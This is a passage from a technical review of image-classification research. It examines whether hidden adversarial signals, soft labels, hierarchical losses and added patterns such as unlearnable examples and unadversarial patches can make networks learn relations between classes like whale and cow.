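These experiments show that an image can contain hidden signals for any two classes, even unrelated ones. Finding traces of both "whale" and "cow" in a perturbation would therefore not be evidence that the two are related. The 250 images with differing mistakes are more informative. If a perturbation towards "whale" makes a second network answer "cow" more often than "shark", regardless of what the photograph shows, the hidden signal for whales probably overlaps with the one for cows. Like the relabelling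 test, this would need CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10.

### How far meaning and looks agree

Even with a suitable collection, an error can reveal a relation of meaning only where meaning and appearance disagree. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) measured how often the two disagree across all pairs of CIFAR-100 classes.

They used five measures of similarity in meaning, all computed from WordNet. Some count the links between two classes, some compare the categories above them, and one weighs how specific those categories are. They also used five measures of visual similarity. Four of these compare every test image of one class with every test image of the other. Two average the differences between matching pixels, a third compares local structure, and a fourth compares summaries of the overall scene. The fifth measure is how often five trained ResNet-32 networks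 confused the two classes.

They averaged each set of five and compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank all pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Their pairs included each class with itself, so as a baseline they used a measure that shows only whether the two classes are identical.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Baseline in place of meaning |
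|---|---|---|
| Meaning and looks | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Meaning and network confusions | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Looks (without confusions) and network confusions | 0.21 | n/a |

Meaning and looks agree only slightly better than the baseline. Confusions, on the other hand, follow meaning more closely than they follow looks. A standard formula estimates how much of the link between meaning and confusions would remain if looks were held constant:

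(0.39 − 0.23 × 0.21) / √((1 − 0.23²)(1 − 0.21²)) ≈ 0.36

This is only approximate, because the 0.23 comes from an average that includes the confusions. If it holds, appearance explains almost none of the tendency to confuse related classes. Brust and Denzler attribute the tendency to the networks' capacity for abstraction, which would fit the idea that networks learn class relations on their own.

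The visual measures, however, are poor. Brust and Denzler point out that moving an image sideways by one pixel can greatly change its pixel-by-pixel distance from other images. Two photographs of the same whale facing opposite ways would count as quite different. The average agreement among the five visual measures is only 0.17, compared with 0.89 among the five measures of meaning. Holding the visual measures constant does not control for most of what a person would call looking alike, so a network that has learned to recognise shapes and textures could produce the 0.39 from appearance alone. Brust and Denzler use the confusions as a measure of visual similarity in one comparison and as the behaviour to be explained in another.

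Examining a network's weights doesn't settle whether its errors follow meaning or appearance. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared classes by the weights that a network's last layer uses to score them. In networks trained on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class selection from ImageNet, the strongest links often joined classes that share a fairly specific WordNet category. Networks whose linked classes shared more specific categories also made errors that matched those links more closely. The method uses no test photographs, so individual test images can't affect the result, but the weights still come from training photographs. Filus and colleagues caution that some links may reflect a shared environment or visual detail instead of meaning.

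Only certain pairs of classes can separate the explanations:

| | Look alike | Look different |
|---|---|---|
| Close in meaning | Oak and maple | Orchid and sunflower, whale and cow |
| Further apart in meaning | Whale and shark, snake and worm | Oak and bus |

Pairs of classes that are close in meaning or appearance, but not both, are useful for testing which of the two a model's errors follow. Brust and Denzler give the example of orchids and sunflowers, which are both flowers but look quite different.

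Tests need to separate the effect of an object's setting from the effects of its meaning and appearance. The three pairs on which Brust and Denzler's measures disagreed most all combined "forest" with an animal that people tend to photograph among trees, so a network that confuses the two may be responding to the background. The whale and shark pair has the same weakness because both animals appear in water. A careful test would add pairs that share only a setting, such as cattle and lawn mowers on grass. Experimenters can also create conflicts between meaning and appearance by training networks on deliberately false class trees.

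Even a well-chosen set of pairs would not show which features caused the errors, because a standard network's robust and non-robust features both contribute to them. A tendency to choose cow over shark could have a visible cause that nobody had thought of.

### Misleading detail in unaltered photographs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, tried to isolate the non-robust part without perturbing anything. They compared a standard and a robust network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and looked for images that only the robust one classified correctly. They suggest that these photographs contain faint detail, which they call a natural jammer, that points to a wrong class and misleads the standard network, while the robust network is less sensitive to it.

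In the main comparison, between two ResNet-50s, the robust network correctly classified 2,140 images that the standard network got wrong, or 4.3% of the validation set, while the standard network was right on 5,002 that the robust one missed. The 2,140 jammed images made up about 18% of the standard network's errors. Across three network designs and two kinds of robust training with small budgets, jammed images made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the validation set.

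To test the role of faint detail, Zhang and colleagues filtered out the images' fine detail and kept only coarser patterns. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, up from none. On images that both networks had got right, its accuracy fell to 85.1%. On images that only the standard network had got right, its accuracy fell to 23.7% under a stronger filter. Fine detail therefore helps the standard network on some images and seems to hurt it on others.

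The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the selection guarantees that the standard network starts at zero. Many of these images are probably close calls, and almost any change will correct some of them. Cropping 2% from the edges and enlarging the rest took 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set and brought 873 new ones in. Some of the 738 left because the robust network now failed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but this trivial crop changed the set about as much as the filter did. Two standard networks from different starting points would also disagree on some images, and the 4.3% to 5.0% can't all be attributed to non-robust features until it is compared with that disagreement.

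Zhang and colleagues then moved the fine detail of jammed images onto the coarse content of photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the jammed image's wrong class in only 0.17% of the pairs. When a jammed image's own fine detail and coarse content were separated and recombined, it kept its wrong class in 99.9% of cases, so the procedure doesn't explain the low rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail causes the network to misclassify an image only when it lines up with the image it came from.

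At the least, the effect of these natural signals depends on the image they appear in. A pattern that makes a network classify one photograph of a whale as a cow won't generally do the same in other images, so it is a poor candidate for a general link between the two classes. The affected images also varied between networks, and the jammed sets of different designs typically had less than 15% of their combined images in common.

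However, the transfer rate could be low even if the signal survives. Suppose the coarse content of a jammed image favours the right class by 1 point and its fine detail favours a wrong class by 2, so the wrong class wins. If the new host's coarse content favours its own class by 10 points, the same detail can still add 2 points to the wrong class without changing the answer. Both networks had classified every host correctly, so many hosts were probably clear cases. Recording how much the wrong class's score rose on the new host would show whether the signal vanished or was just too weak to change the answer.

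For the same reason, natural jammers don't show what optimised perturbations can do. An attack can produce a much stronger signal than a photograph contains. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a perturbation that fools a network on one image can have a similar effect on another. The relabelling experiments also depended on signals that work across many photographs. A signal designed to link whales with cows could therefore also work across many images, even if faint natural patterns do not.

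## Experiments that teach class relations through labels

Ordinary photographs are at best an unreliable source of hidden links between whales and cows, so anyone who wants a network to treat the two as similar will probably have to train it to do so. The usual method is to change the labels or the loss and leave the images unchanged. A hidden signal would be worth using only if it worked at least as well.

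### A loss and a label that follow the class tree

Besides their measure of severity, Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two changes to standard training, both of which work with any class tree.

Their hierarchical cross-entropy splits the usual loss into one term for each level of the tree. Suppose a tree divides animals into mammals and fish, and mammals into whales and cows. Then

p(whale) = p(mammal) × p(whale | mammal)

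and the standard loss, −log p(whale), is the sum of −log p(mammal) and −log p(whale | mammal). Bertinetto and colleagues multiply each term by exp(−αh), where h is the category's depth in the tree, so errors about broad categories cost more than errors within them. If a network gives a whale picture 0.3 for "whale", 0.5 for "cow" and 0.2 for "shark", the standard loss is 1.20. Swapping the values for cow and shark leaves it at 1.20, but with α = 0.5 the hierarchical loss rises from 0.50 to 0.61.

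The other method replaces the single-class label with a soft label. For an image of class C, class A gets a share of the label equal to

exp(−β·d(A, C)) / Σ exp(−β·d(B, C))

where the sum runs over all classes B. The distance d is the height of the lowest category that contains both classes, divided by the height of the tree. With three classes and β = 4, a whale picture might get this label:

| Class | Distance from whale | exp(−4d) | Share of the label |
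|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Cow | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Shark | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A large β gives the ordinary label, and β = 0 gives every class the same share. The 2022 study's split labels were a cruder version of this idea.

For a picture of a whale, the hierarchical loss favours "cow" over "shark" only while the network gives "whale" a probability below 100%, because at 100% the loss is zero. The soft label, by contrast, trains the network to give "cow" a probability of 23% even on the clearest picture of a whale.

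### The price of milder mistakes

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods on tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 ImageNet classes in a WordNet tree of height 13, and iNaturalist 2019, which has 1,010 species in a biological taxonomy. All the networks were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet.

| Collection | Training | Right answers | Average distance over mistakes | Average distance over all images |
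|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H | Standard | 68.4% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| | Hierarchical loss, α = 0.2 | 67.7% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| | Hierarchical loss, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| | Soft labels, β = 30 | 68.3% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| | Soft labels, β = 5 | 62.7% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist | Standard | 56.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| | Hierarchical loss, α = 0.1 | 56.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| | Hierarchical loss, α = 0.5 | 47.9% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
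| | Soft labels, β = 30 | 56.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| | Soft labels, β = 10 | 44.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

On iNaturalist, the gentle settings made mistakes slightly milder without reducing accuracy. The strong settings lowered the average severity of mistakes further, but they reduced accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points and did worse than standard training when averaged over all images. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that this trade-off may be related to the one between accuracy and robustness.

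With many classes, part of the loss in accuracy comes from the formula for the soft labels. Every wrong class gets at least exp(−β) times the true class's share of the probability. With β = 4 and 1,010 species, the true class therefore gets at most about 5%. This probably contributed to the very low accuracy that Sani and Anand report for such labels on iNaturalist.

### Newer methods without the loss of accuracy

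Sani and Anand's method, Hier-COS, largely avoids the trade-off. It gives every category in the tree its own axis in the network's internal representation. In a three-level tree, training would push a whale picture towards 0.24 on "animal", 0.29 on "mammal" and 0.47 on "whale". A cow picture has the same targets on the first two axes and 0.47 on "cow". The separate axes keep the two classes distinguishable, while the shared axes bring them together, much as the shared fourth block of pixels did in the toy case of whales, cows and sharks.

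| Collection and network | Training | Right answers | Average distance over mistakes | Average distance of the 20 top answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 77.8% | 2.33 | 3.19 |
| | Hier-COS | 77.8% | 2.21 | 2.17 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | Standard | 70.9% | 2.23 | 3.37 |
| | Hier-COS | 71.2% | 2.06 | 1.72 |
| iNaturalist, ViT | Standard | 78.4% | 1.72 | 2.61 |
| | Hier-COS | 80.8% | 1.73 | 1.61 |
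| Aircraft models | Standard | 79.6% | 2.09 | 2.67 |
| | Hier-COS | 81.8% | 2.09 | 2.44 |

Hier-COS changes the network's wrong answers only a little, and not at all on the aircraft dataset or with ViT, a newer type of network, but it greatly changes which classes rank just below the first choice. On CIFAR-100, the top 20 answers have an average distance of 2.17, close to the lowest possible value of 2.06. A network can therefore learn a class tree almost completely while its mistakes hardly become milder. This makes mistake severity a poor test of whether a hidden signal has taught a relation, and the ranking of the other classes a more sensitive one.

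Specialised collections show larger effects on mistakes. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two networks on 219 images of diatoms, microscopic algae. One was trained only on species names, and the other on every taxonomic level from class to species. Each misidentified the species in 67 images, but the second still got the genus right in 62 of them, against 45 for the first. Because the totals are equal, the flaw in average severity cannot explain the difference, although 67 mistakes is a small sample. *H²EDL* (2026) reports a smaller gain on aircraft. With its method, 46.2% of mistakes still named the right manufacturer, against 38.9% with standard training at about the same accuracy. In both cases, related classes probably share visible details, such as the pattern of a diatom's shell or the shape of an aircraft's nose.

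A classifier can make milder mistakes without its network learning how classes are related. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* describes a method that leaves a trained network unchanged and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a network gives 0.40 to "shark", 0.35 to "whale" and 0.25 to "cow", and confusing the two mammals costs 1 while confusing either with a shark costs 3. Answering "shark" then has an expected cost of 1.80, "cow" 1.55 and "whale" 1.45, so the method answers "whale". The relation comes entirely from the table of costs, so a test of hidden signals should use the network's raw scores.

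### A shuffled class tree

These class trees mostly follow appearance, so the results so far don't show whether labels can teach a relation that conflicts with appearance. Bertinetto and colleagues tested this by randomising the nodes of their class trees, so that a bird's closest relatives might be a beetle and a flower. They repeated the training with the shuffled trees and measured severity on those same trees.

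Shuffling the tree made the mistakes much more severe. Bertinetto and colleagues plot the results for iNaturalist, call the size of the deterioration "remarkable", and report a similar trend on tieredImageNet-H. The top 20 answers also matched the shuffled tree much less closely than they had matched the real one. The researchers conclude that properties of the data may limit which relations someone can impose this way.

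Yet for several values of α and β, the networks with shuffled trees made fewer mistakes overall. Bertinetto and colleagues suggest that a realistic tree keeps a network from exploiting chance correlations. A simpler explanation for the result with soft labels is that the real tree gives part of each oak's label to maples, which are already hard to tell from oaks. The shuffled tree gives that part to something like a bus, which is easy to tell from an oak.

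Two other studies found that random trees do worse. *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) compared a standard classification of instruments with ten shuffled versions. The best shuffled tree matched the real one in classification performance, but its mistakes were much more severe when measured on its own tree. However, the study tested instruments that were absent from training, and a model can't infer a new instrument's place in a shuffled tree from its sound. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), where the tree is part of the classifier's design, random groupings consistently gave the lowest accuracy of three ways to build the tree.

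### Whether the images, the method or the measure is at fault

Some of the deterioration comes from the measure. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that about a third of a standard network's mistakes on CIFAR-100 landed in the right group of five classes. If the classes were shuffled into new groups of five, the expected share for the same network would drop to 4%, because only 4 of the 99 wrong answers would be in the right group. If training on the shuffled groups then raised the share to 20%, the network would have learned a good deal but would still score worse than the standard network did on the real groups. Bertinetto and colleagues compare shuffled trees with real ones in their discussion, but the fairer baseline is a standard network scored on the same shuffled tree.

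The method also has a limit, because soft labels change what a network answers about a class without changing which images it confuses. Suppose a shuffled tree makes buses the closest relatives of whales, and roses the closest relatives of sharks. A network that has learned the soft labels perfectly sees an unclear picture of a whale and considers it 45% likely to be a whale and 55% likely to be a shark. Its best output is a blend of the two labels:

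| Answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.55 × 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Whale | 0.45 × 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Rose | 0.55 × 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Bus | 0.45 × 0.23 | 0.10 |

The network predicts "shark", which is a severe mistake on the shuffled tree, even though the network has learned that tree. On the real tree, oaks and maples are both alike and related, so the same kind of confusion is mild.

A taught relation can change the network's answer when it assigns similar probabilities to classes that don't look alike. Suppose it would give a badly blurred picture a 38% chance of being a shark, 34% a whale and 28% a cow. Training with soft labels that link whales to cows can change the answer to whale, at 32% against 29% for shark, assuming that sharks have an equally close relative of their own, such as trout. If the relations survived the last 100 epochs of training, this would help explain why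 the staged model of 2022 did best on heavily damaged images, without hidden signals. It also fits the 2023 follow-up, in which the arbitrary groups raised the share of mild mistakes only under attack.

Bertinetto and colleagues started with networks trained on ImageNet, whose weights already reflected appearance, and then changed those weights in very small steps. This may have made the shuffled trees harder to learn. Training from scratch might give a different result.

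Nothing visible in a new picture of a whale suggests a bus, so the network can learn the link only by recognising the whale and associating it with what its label contained. The shuffled-tree test is therefore good evidence that ordinary mistakes follow appearance even when the labels don't, but weak evidence that labels can't teach an arbitrary relation. A hidden signal could help, because a faint pattern common to whales and cows would give the network something in the images themselves to connect them.

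### Soft labels from a teacher network

Soft labels need not come from a tree. In distillation, a method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger network or a group of networks, called the teacher. The teacher's scores are first divided by a number called the temperature, which makes its small probabilities large enough to learn from. If a teacher scores a whale picture 10 for "whale", 7 for "shark" and 2 for "cow", the resulting label is:

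| | Whale | Shark | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| Temperature 4 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The student learns that this whale is more like a shark than a cow, which it could not have learned from a single-class label. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that their soft labels supply such relations directly from a tree of classes. The teacher in the example had to learn them from photographs with single-class labels, and whales look like sharks in photographs. Distillation therefore passes on relations based on appearance unless the teacher has been trained to represent other relations.

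Soft labels from a teacher trained on text may better reflect what the classes mean. *Alternating Training-based Label Smoothing Enhances Prompt Generalization* (2025) gets soft labels from CLIP in two ways. One uses the similarity between CLIP's representations of the class names, so every whale picture gets the same label. The other uses CLIP's predictions for each image, so a whale in murky water can get a different label from a whale on a beach. The labels for individual images should follow appearance more closely, but those based on class names also depend partly on appearance because CLIP was trained on images as well as text.

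### Relations from class names and other text

Language models trained only on text avoid this problem. The text-based similarities that Filus and Cruz-Duarte used to choose targets for their attacks could also supply soft labels. They argue that such continuous scores are most useful for distant classes, where WordNet's path similarity is least informative.

An older method, DeViSE, trains a network to place each image near a representation of its class name learned from text. When Bertinetto and colleagues tested it on tieredImageNet-H, it lowered the average distance between the predicted and correct classes in mistakes only from 6.97 to 6.92, while accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.7%. However, they measured distance in WordNet's tree, which leaves out any relations that are present in text but absent from that tree.

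Language models can also help without any further training. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* uses a language model to write class descriptions that take the tree into account, and CLIP compares images with those descriptions. This led to fewer severe mistakes than the other methods tested on four of five collections. On the fifth, SUN-324, it made slightly more of the most severe mistakes than one competing method.

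*Complexity Induction* (Abramov, 2026) offers evidence on where a network finds the relations its labels indicate. Abramov used artificial pictures of three shapes in four colours and made soft labels from the overlap between class names, so "red-circle" was related to "red-triangle" because both contain "red". He left two of the twelve combinations out of training and tested whether the network could name them.

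With ordinary labels, the model never recognised the missing classes, presumably because training had only pushed their scores down. With soft labels, it recognised 70.8% of red circles and 56.7% of yellow triangles, averaged over 80 runs. Red triangles and blue circles had both raised the "red-circle" score during training, and a red circle shares its colour with the first and its shape with the second. When the missing classes were green circles and blue triangles instead, the model recognised 41.9% of the green circles and 0.2% of the blue triangles.

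Abramov then took a network trained on ordinary labels, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on soft labels. The network recognised 70.7% of red circles and 83.8% of yellow triangles, so the frozen layers had already separated colour from shape, and the soft labels mainly taught the last layer to use that separation. Adding copies of images with deliberately wrong but related labels to the training improved the representation itself, raising the scores on the same test to 93.5% and 88.7%. Wrong labels chosen at random lowered both scores below those of the ordinary network.

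These results come from a single author's toy images, in which colour and shape are easy to see. But they suggest that soft labels work best when they reflect features already visible in the images. Whales and cows share few visible features, so labels alone would probably work less well for relating them.

### Protecting the broad class under attack

Teaching a network class relations through labels might help against attacks if it stopped a small perturbation from moving an image into a distant class. Ma and colleagues examined this on CIFAR-100, and their results also provide another check on the finding that robust models make worse mistakes. TRADES, in the table below, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for the original and perturbed images. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

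| Training | Right class | Right group | Share of mistakes in the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.2% | 82.6% | 35% |
| Adversarial | 58.6% | 69.8% | 27% |
| TRADES | 57.1% | 67.7% | 25% |

These figures for clean images agree with those of Abreu and Bai and their colleagues. Ma and colleagues also list the shares separately, as 34% to 36% for all three networks, but these values are inconsistent with the accuracies they report. On a 25-class selection from CIFAR-100, the share calculated from the accuracies is again highest for the standard network, at 73% compared with 63% and 61% for the other two.

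Ma and colleagues noticed that the usual attack often moves an image only to a related class, so they built an attack that tries every class outside the right group until it succeeds. As a defence, they trained one network to choose the group and a separate network for each group to choose the class within it. They multiply the two probabilities to get the final answer. The next table compares this design with a single network, both trained adversarially. "Under attack" is the share of images that the new attack failed to move out of their group.

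| Collection | Clean accuracy, single | Clean accuracy, split | Under attack, single | Under attack, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 79.8% | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 57.5% | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6% | 48.5% | 24.0% | 24.4% |

The split design clearly helps with two or five groups. With the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues call the gain of 0.4 points significant, but they ran the attack on only 1,000 images, so the gain amounts to four images. With TRADES, the gain was one image. The design also lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

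Other methods use the tree when adversarially training a single network. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) starts training on broad categories and moves gradually to narrow ones. It reports better robustness and milder mistakes under attack. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) extends class trees to models such as CLIP. It also tries several trees at once, each grouping the same classes into different broader categories.

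Ma and colleagues found a serious weakness in one such approach. On CIFAR-10, where the two groups are animals and vehicles, they added a loss term for choosing the wrong group:

| Images in the right group | Ordinary loss | Loss with the group term |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| Usual attack | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Attack aimed at the other group | 77.4% | 22.3% |

By the first two measures, the network had learned the groups better. But changing each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps could make it assign most images to the other group. Abreu and colleagues tested their staged model only with attacks in which any wrong answer counted as a success, so the model may have the same weakness even though its mistakes under attack were mild.

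The result also suggests that a network can learn a grouping from its labels and base it on non-robust features. But quirks of a single network, like those Nakkiran exploited, could produce the same collapse, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether their perturbations worked on other networks.

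## Experiments that write a chosen signal into images

Images of whales and cows have little in common, and labels don't change that, but an added pattern could. Researchers already add patterns to images to stop people from training on them, to trace where they end up, or to make objects easier to recognise. None of the studies below set out to teach class relations, but they can show whether a network learns an added pattern, whether it preserves a relation between two patterns, and whether the effect lasts after the pattern is removed.

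### Patterns that crowd out the content

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced a way to protect personal photographs, such as pictures of faces, from unauthorised training. The method adds a perturbation that lowers the network's loss, whereas an adversarial perturbation raises it. The label becomes so easy to predict from the perturbation that the network learns little from the rest of the image. All images of a class can share one perturbation, or each image can have its own.

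Most of these experiments let each pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, that can add up to a total change of 1.7, more than three times the limit of 0.5 in the original relabelling experiment.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images altered with five existing kinds of pattern. The networks classified between 11.8% and 18.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.4% after training on unaltered images. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) attributes such results to shortcuts. The patterns it examined are linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of pixel values can sort them by class. Artificial patterns with this property had the same effect, and networks relied on them heavily even when they were too faint to see. *Poisons that are learned faster are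 more effective* (2022) also concludes that networks appear to learn patterns shared within a class in preference to the images' content.

Linear separability helps networks learn a pattern but isn't necessary. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the patterns without the photographs. It classified most kinds almost perfectly but got only 39.6% right for autoregressive patterns, which follow a rule that links each pixel value to its neighbours. Accuracy was higher on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, at 53.9%, yet networks learn the autoregressive patterns too. The relation between two classes could therefore apparently be a similarity between two rules, as well as the cosine between two fixed shapes used in the invented example of whale, cow and shark patterns.

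These studies give little evidence on whether class relations survive. Their designers wanted every label to be easy to predict, so they had no reason to make the patterns of related classes overlap. The studies also report mainly accuracy rather than which classes the networks confuse.

*Radioactive data* (2020) comes closer to a test with a method for tracing training data. The method gives each class a random direction, called a mark, in a network's internal representation. As *Mendata* (2023) describes it, the data owner makes small changes to some training images so that their representations move towards the mark of their class. A classifier trained on these images learns weights for each class that point slightly towards that class's mark. The owner can then compute the cosine between each mark and the corresponding weights, and the probability of getting such a value by chance.

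Someone can therefore detect a trace of the pattern in the classifier without showing it a marked image. The marks are independent of one another, so they contain no relations for the classifier to preserve. Someone could instead give whales and cows marks with a cosine of 0.8 and check whether the two classes' weights also move closer together. They might not, because a classifier can learn to cancel the overlap.

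### Pretrained networks filter out many patterns

Most people who train an image classifier today start from a network that has already learned from a large collection. Wang and colleagues tested how the patterns fare in this case. They took a ResNet-18 with pretrained weights, froze the first two of its four blocks, and trained the rest on the altered images. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

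| Pattern in the training images | Trained from scratch | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 90.5% |
| Error-minimising (the original method) | 18.5% | 64.9% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.3% | 45.8% |
| Autoregressive | 13.9% | 79.3% |

The frozen blocks filter out much of the pattern. Their representations of an image with and without the pattern had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pretrained early layers responding mainly to coarse structure, which holds most of the energy in natural images, while the added patterns have relatively more energy in fine detail.

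Wang and colleagues then designed a pattern to get past the filter. They constrained it so that pairs of channels in the early layers respond together much as they do to the clean image. With early layers pretrained on ImageNet and frozen, this pattern limited accuracy to 33.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.4% on CIFAR-100. The best of seven other methods limited it to 46.9% and 40.7%.

The paper calls these perturbations "semantic", but not in any sense that matters for class relations. The matched statistics describe texture, and they are matched between an image and its own altered version. A whale picture with such a pattern produces early-layer activations like those of a natural photograph, but this resemblance carries no information about how whales relate to cows. The result does set a condition for writing a relation into images. The pattern has to reach the layers that represent classes, and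 a pattern of fine detail may never do so.

Tuning a pattern to one set of pretrained weights is not a general solution either. These patterns held accuracy to 28% when a network started from those weights, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when it started from others.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Priors Backfire*, that pretrained networks bypass the patterns and learn the real content. To keep the network dependent on the pattern, they tie each perturbation to a designated wrong class. Unlike the original method, this links pairs of classes, but the link blocks learning and doesn't make a network treat the two classes as similar while still telling them apart.

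### Patterns that mislead adversarial training

Adversarial training should weaken an added pattern, because it reduces a network's reliance on anything a small change can reverse. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) confirms that adversarial training defeats the original error-minimising patterns and proposes new ones designed to withstand it. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, with some settings of adversarial training changed, networks could learn the image content despite the new patterns.

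Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, asked whether the resulting networks can also withstand attacks. They analysed a version of the toy case with one strong pixel and many faint ones, and added a pattern that moves every pixel by ε towards the correct label. If the faint pixels have a signal of 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the average pixel values, multiplied by the label, are:

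| | Strong pixel | Each faint pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Training images with the pattern | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| The same after an attack of 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The same after an attack of 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Adversarial training with the usual budget of 0.2 only cancels the added pattern. The faint pixels keep the signal they have in ordinary images, so the network uses them as a standard model would. With at least 300 faint pixels and noise of no more than 0.26 in each pixel, the network's accuracy on ordinary images is below 1% under an attack with a budget of 0.2. A network that used only the strong pixel would be more than 99% accurate.

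Training with a budget of 0.3 solves the problem in this example. Tao and colleagues prove that a budget twice the size of the added pattern is enough for any data, and they recommend about 1.5 to 1.75 times its size in practice. A pattern that moves every pixel against the correct label does not cause this damage in their model, because adversarial training still leads the network to rely on the strong pixel.

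The analysis covers only two classes, so it doesn't address class relations, but it gives a clear example of an effect that persists after the pattern is removed. The effect persists because the pattern strengthens a signal that ordinary images already contain, and the network continues to use that signal. An arbitrary pattern doesn't correspond to any such signal in ordinary images.

### A signal that requires knowing the answer

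A pattern can also help a network at test time. In an earlier paper, *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020), Tao, Feng and colleagues perturbed test images towards their correct classes. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.4% to 100%. It also raised the accuracy of a network whose training labels were 90% noise from 9.8% to 100%, and that of an untrained network with a simpler design from 8.6% to 99.6%.

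The untrained network had learned nothing about the classes, so its right answers came from the perturbations. In *Benign Adversarial Attack*, Sang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) computed one perturbation for each CIFAR-10 class that works on most images, and added it to a blank image instead of a photograph. The network classified the result as the intended class with 100% confidence.

In both experiments, the people who added the signal had to know which class they wanted the network to predict. This is the main difficulty with using hidden signals to teach class relations. If the whale pattern has to be present when the network sees a new photograph, someone must already know the photograph shows a whale, so the network isn't needed to classify it.

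Software could add the pattern automatically, but it would have to guess the class first. If it guesses correctly for 80% of images, the other 20% get the wrong pattern. A whale that looks like a shark would probably get the shark pattern, which would make the mistake harder to correct.

Adding the pattern only during training avoids this, but the network may come to depend on something that ordinary images lack. It could even have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose training pictures of whales and cows share a pattern that shark pictures don't have. The pattern rules out "shark", so the network only needs the visible content for the easy task of separating whales from cows. It can do that without learning that a whale's tail fin is horizontal and a shark's is vertical. On ordinary photographs, it might then confuse whales with sharks more often than a network that never saw the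 pattern. No one seems to have tested this, but the experiments on unlearnable images suggest that the risk is serious.

### Marking the object itself

One solution is to put the signal on the object, so that every photograph of it contains the signal. The person marking the object then has to identify it only once. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Unadversarial Examples* for settings such as factories and landing pads, where a designer controls both the network and the objects in its input images. They note that anyone who controlled every pixel of an image could write the label into it.

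Salman and colleagues started with a trained network and left it unchanged. For each class they optimised a small patch, pasting it into training images at random positions and angles and adjusting its pixels to make the correct answer more likely. They then tested the patches on new images:

- On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a patch covering a twentieth of the image raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.3%. This is presumably a relative gain, because such a network already gets about 76% of the images right.
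- On photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, patches of the same size raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. The patches had not been optimised for damaged images.

They also printed patches, taped them to four household objects, and photographed the objects with a phone from many angles. These are the shares of photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly:

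| Object | Without a patch | With a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

All eight percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, so there were probably only 18 poses per object, but the patch helped with every object. The effect also survived printing, lighting and a phone camera, which would probably destroy a pattern of one or two brightness steps. The drawback is that anyone can see the patch.

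Salman and colleagues optimised each patch for a single class, so their results don't show whether patches can express relations between classes. Manufacturers could try to express these relations by giving similar patches to cough syrup and prescription drugs. If the household robot in Abreu and colleagues' example then misread a partly covered patch, it would be more likely to bring another medicine than apple juice. This approach would not work for whales in the sea, or for any photograph taken before someone marked its subject.

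### A signal used only in training

The other possible solution is to use the pattern to shape representations the network also uses for ordinary images. The 2022 staged training was an attempt at something like this. This can only work if ordinary images activate whatever the pattern has changed.

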